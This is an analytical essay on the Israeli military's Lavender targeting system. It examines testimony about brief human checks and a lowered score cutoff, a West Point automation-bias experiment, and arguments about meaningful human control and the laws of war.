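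The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own work. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* later attributed it to "intelligence officers" in general, which makes it sound like a norm. The claim that officers checked only whether the target was male has wider support. Several of +972's sources described this check as the protocol for junior militants, and a person familiar with the work told The Washington Post that at certain times the army required no other corroboration. The whole process took longer than 20 seconds, but finding the person at home and estimating civilian deaths don't test whether he is a militant.

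It is harder to show that the officers trusted Lavender too much. B. said they checked more at first and stopped once they saw that the system was "getting it right" most of the time, which could be how a bias developed. But another source, who defended the practice, knew about the margin of error. He thought that checking a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time, and he was willing to risk "attacking by mistake". People can condemn his decision to tolerate the system's mistakes without calling it automation bias, since he wasn't overestimating its accuracy.

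The testimony also suggests that officers' reliance on Lavender came partly from army policy. Sources said that once the army had approved Lavender's lists, it essentially asked officers to treat the machine's output as an order and didn't require them to find out why it had marked someone. An officer who skips a check because the procedure doesn't require it may still distrust the machine.

The lowered cutoff adds little to the case for automation bias or a loss of human control. Officers who deferred too much to Lavender would strike the people it rated highly and stop at the end of the list. But B. described officers who reached the end of the list and went on to targets whom Lavender rated as less likely to be militants.

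The lower threshold could still matter indirectly, because the officers' trust rested partly on the 90 percent figure, which didn't cover people below the threshold in force when staff measured it. If officers gave the added names the same 20-second check, they were relying on Lavender where its accuracy hadn't been tested, even if their original trust was reasonable. B. did not say whether the checks changed on days when the threshold was lower.

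### Were the checks really so short?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that initial reporting of operators having only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use instead reflected "the confidence levels accepted by human commanders". They cite only the Post's investigation for this.

That investigation supports them only in part. The Post reported that vetting a recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours, much longer than 20 seconds. But that range covers recommendations from both Lavender and the Gospel, which mainly suggests buildings, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a person. The article also has evidence of very short checks. One soldier said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. The person who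 described the male-only check said that the army first halved the intelligence work, which was acceptable in a war, but "then they sometimes cut all the work". Practice evidently varied a lot, so "likely incorrect" is too strong.

The part about confidence levels is more convincing, and it is consistent with B.'s account. A cutoff is a kind of confidence level, and someone had to accept it. But Kahn and colleagues equate these levels with Israel's "established rules of engagement", whereas B. described a level that moved when targets ran out. The Post reported that the army reduced the corroboration it required, but not that commanders chose a score.

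Kahn and colleagues attribute over-reliance mainly to human error, but they make an exception when standard procedures instruct operators to follow an algorithm's recommendations uncritically. They argue that the cause is then a decision by senior levels of the organisation rather than an individual operator's automation bias. The officers described such a procedure for Lavender. If they were right, Lavender is a poor example of automation bias even if every check took 20 seconds.

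### The West Point experiment

Most of the paper is about an experiment. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each one. After answering, they usually received advice, attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

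| Result in the easier rounds, with advice from an algorithm | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same mistake, counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to follow correct advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures measure automation bias better, because the raw ones include trials in which the advice was correct and nobody could make this mistake. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. Some of the raw gap may reflect skill, since people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. But the gap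 remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when they did not (4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to the public. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is a good habit, but it could mislead an officer who had heard the 90 percent figure and didn't know that the cutoff had since fallen.

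A survey can't reproduce the pressure that B. described. The cadets risked nothing, and the course director offered them bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course for taking part. No superior shouted at them for more targets, and they weren't grieving for people killed in an attack. They also judged each aircraft before they saw the advice, whereas Lavender's users started with its output.

Repetition also affects automation bias. People make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. In the experiment, the advice was right or wrong at random over only ten rounds, so the cadets had no long run of correct advice to make them careless. B. had seen that Lavender was right most of the time and was checking dozens of names a day. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial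 Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) reports that human rights organisations have warned of "routinization" among officers who work with such systems.

The experiment is decent evidence that future officers need not be unusually prone to automation bias, and the researchers suggest that training helps. But the experiment can't show what Israeli officers did when their procedure required them to rely on the machine.

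### What the cutoff decides

Human control means people can understand, check and refuse what a system proposes, not just formally approve it. Two armies could use the same scoring system and lower the cutoff by the same amount, adding 10,000 names.

In one army, an analyst investigates every person independently and rejects anyone without enough other evidence against them. The lower cutoff mainly gives the analysts more people to investigate, and more of their investigations end in rejection. It can still cause harm because analysts make mistakes. If 5,000 of the added people are not militants and analysts wrongly approve 2 percent of them, the army will add 100 civilians to its targets. In the other army, an officer confirms only that the person is male, and a tracking program detects when he comes home. Nearly all of the men added can then become targets, so the cutoff largely determines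 who is attacked.

The difference in labour is large. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's "target factory" early in the war. The table shows how long they would take to check 10,000 names if they all shared the work.

| Time spent on each name | Total work | Work for each of 300 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (B.'s estimate) | about 56 hours | 11 minutes |
| 3 minutes (the shortest vetting time in the Post) | 500 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
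| 5 hours (the longest) | 50,000 hours | about 167 hours |

How much the cutoff matters therefore depends on how targets are reviewed. If an analyst independently verifies every target, as the military says, a lower cutoff mostly means more work for analysts. But if B. is right about the checks, changing one number could put thousands more households at risk. Both may be right, since Kingsley found that practice differed between units.

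The figures also suggest that B.'s two claims are consistent with each other. Lowering the cutoff quickly fixes a shortage of targets only if checking is quick too. If each name took five hours to check, a longer list would do little to satisfy a commander shouting for targets that afternoon. But both claims come from B., so their consistency doesn't corroborate either one.

In the army with brief checks, whoever sets the cutoff controls roughly how many people it attacks but not which individuals. The officer who approves each name could formally refuse it but has almost no information that would justify refusing. Senior commanders may know even less. The Post reported that they were not informed whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, and a former senior official said, "Everything was treated as the same". A commander without that information could not tell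 whether a name would have passed the earlier cutoff.

Ben Daniel argues that when people approve targets in seconds, we can learn very little from their approval about who is being killed or on what scale. A change in the cutoff is a good example, because each approval looks the same before and after it. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, accepts that Lavender is not one, since a human separately decides whether to strike, but says that its use demonstrates a "loss of meaningful human control". If B.'s account is right, that fairly describes decisions about individuals but not the campaign as a whole, because people were still deciding how much to bomb and adjusting the system to keep up.

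### Does scoring people break the laws of war?

The international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak argue that it does in a 2026 paper, *Automating Civilian Harm*, which they discuss in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. They say that using software such as Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. As the interview's title suggests, they blame the method itself and not just careless operators. Some civilians will always resemble known militants, so the system will mark civilians even when it works as designed. The interview's German version, *Automatisierte Todeslisten* (2026), reports that Woodcock and Rehak want such systems shut down immediately.

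The duty to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt supports their conclusion. Under Red Cross guidance quoted in The Intercept's *American Drone Assassinations May Violate International Law, Experts Say* (2015), "the person must be presumed to be protected against direct attack" in such cases. The guidance is controversial within the American defence establishment, and neither the United States nor Israel has ratified Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the presumption. Still, a middling score practically records doubt, and if nobody tries to resolve that doubt before a strike, the presumption should protect the person.

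One objection is that every targeting process needs some standard of proof. If any doubt protected a person, soldiers could hardly attack anyone who wasn't in uniform. An analyst who relies on an informant and an intercepted call also accepts some chance of error, usually without putting a number on it. B. thought the machine was an improvement because he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had just lost a friend.

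This objection defeats the claim that scoring people is unlawful in itself. An army could use scores only to decide whom to investigate, and a careful investigation could then resolve the doubt. The objection is a much weaker defense of the practice B. described, in which the score was nearly all the evidence and the standard changed from day to day.

A shortage of targets seems a weak reason to lower the standard, because it isn't evidence about any particular person. Other circumstances can reasonably affect how sure a soldier must be. A guard who sees someone running towards a checkpoint has seconds to decide, and people could die if the guard waits. But if an army lowers the cutoff because it has run out of targets, on Tuesday it can bomb a man whose score fell just short on Monday, on the same evidence. Commanders can weigh the military value of a strike against the expected harm to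 civilians, but that value isn't evidence that the target is a militant. An army that chose the pace itself also can't easily say that it had no time to check.

The army could answer that the original cutoff was stricter than the law required, so the lower one was also lawful. That is possible, because armies often adopt rules stricter than the law. But the army would need evidence that people with the lower scores were likely enough to be militants, and no officer described a test of that. The shortage of targets can't help justify the strikes, though it doesn't prove they were unlawful.

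Rehak (2026), in *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, says the actual goal of systems like Lavender is to produce civilian harm. B.'s testimony about the cutoff doesn't show that, since he said only that commanders wanted more targets.

### How scholars describe the testimony

Some academic accounts of Lavender differ from the testimony in ways that affect the claim about the cutoff. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes Lavender as ranking people by the likelihood that they "pose a threat", but the officers said it rated how likely people were to be militants. If the score measured threat, lowering the cutoff would mean attacking less dangerous people, whereas on the officers' account it meant attacking people who were less likely to be militants.

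*From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six systems, including Lavender, and lists "weak user compliance that nullifies human oversight mechanisms" among the features that enable authoritarianism. That phrase would be a misleading description of Lavender, because officers who checked only whether a target was male said they were following the procedure.

Woodcock makes a different mistake in the interview when she says the Israeli military describes Lavender as an advanced system for tracking down and targeting militants. The military says it is only a database. She is more careful about the threshold, saying that one "can be set" but not that anyone lowered it.

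Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg, a lecturer in international relations at King's College London, told +972 Magazine that he was struck by "the degree of autonomy and reliability that the armed forces gave this technology". His description fits the testimony better, because the officers also said the army had decided how far to rely on Lavender.
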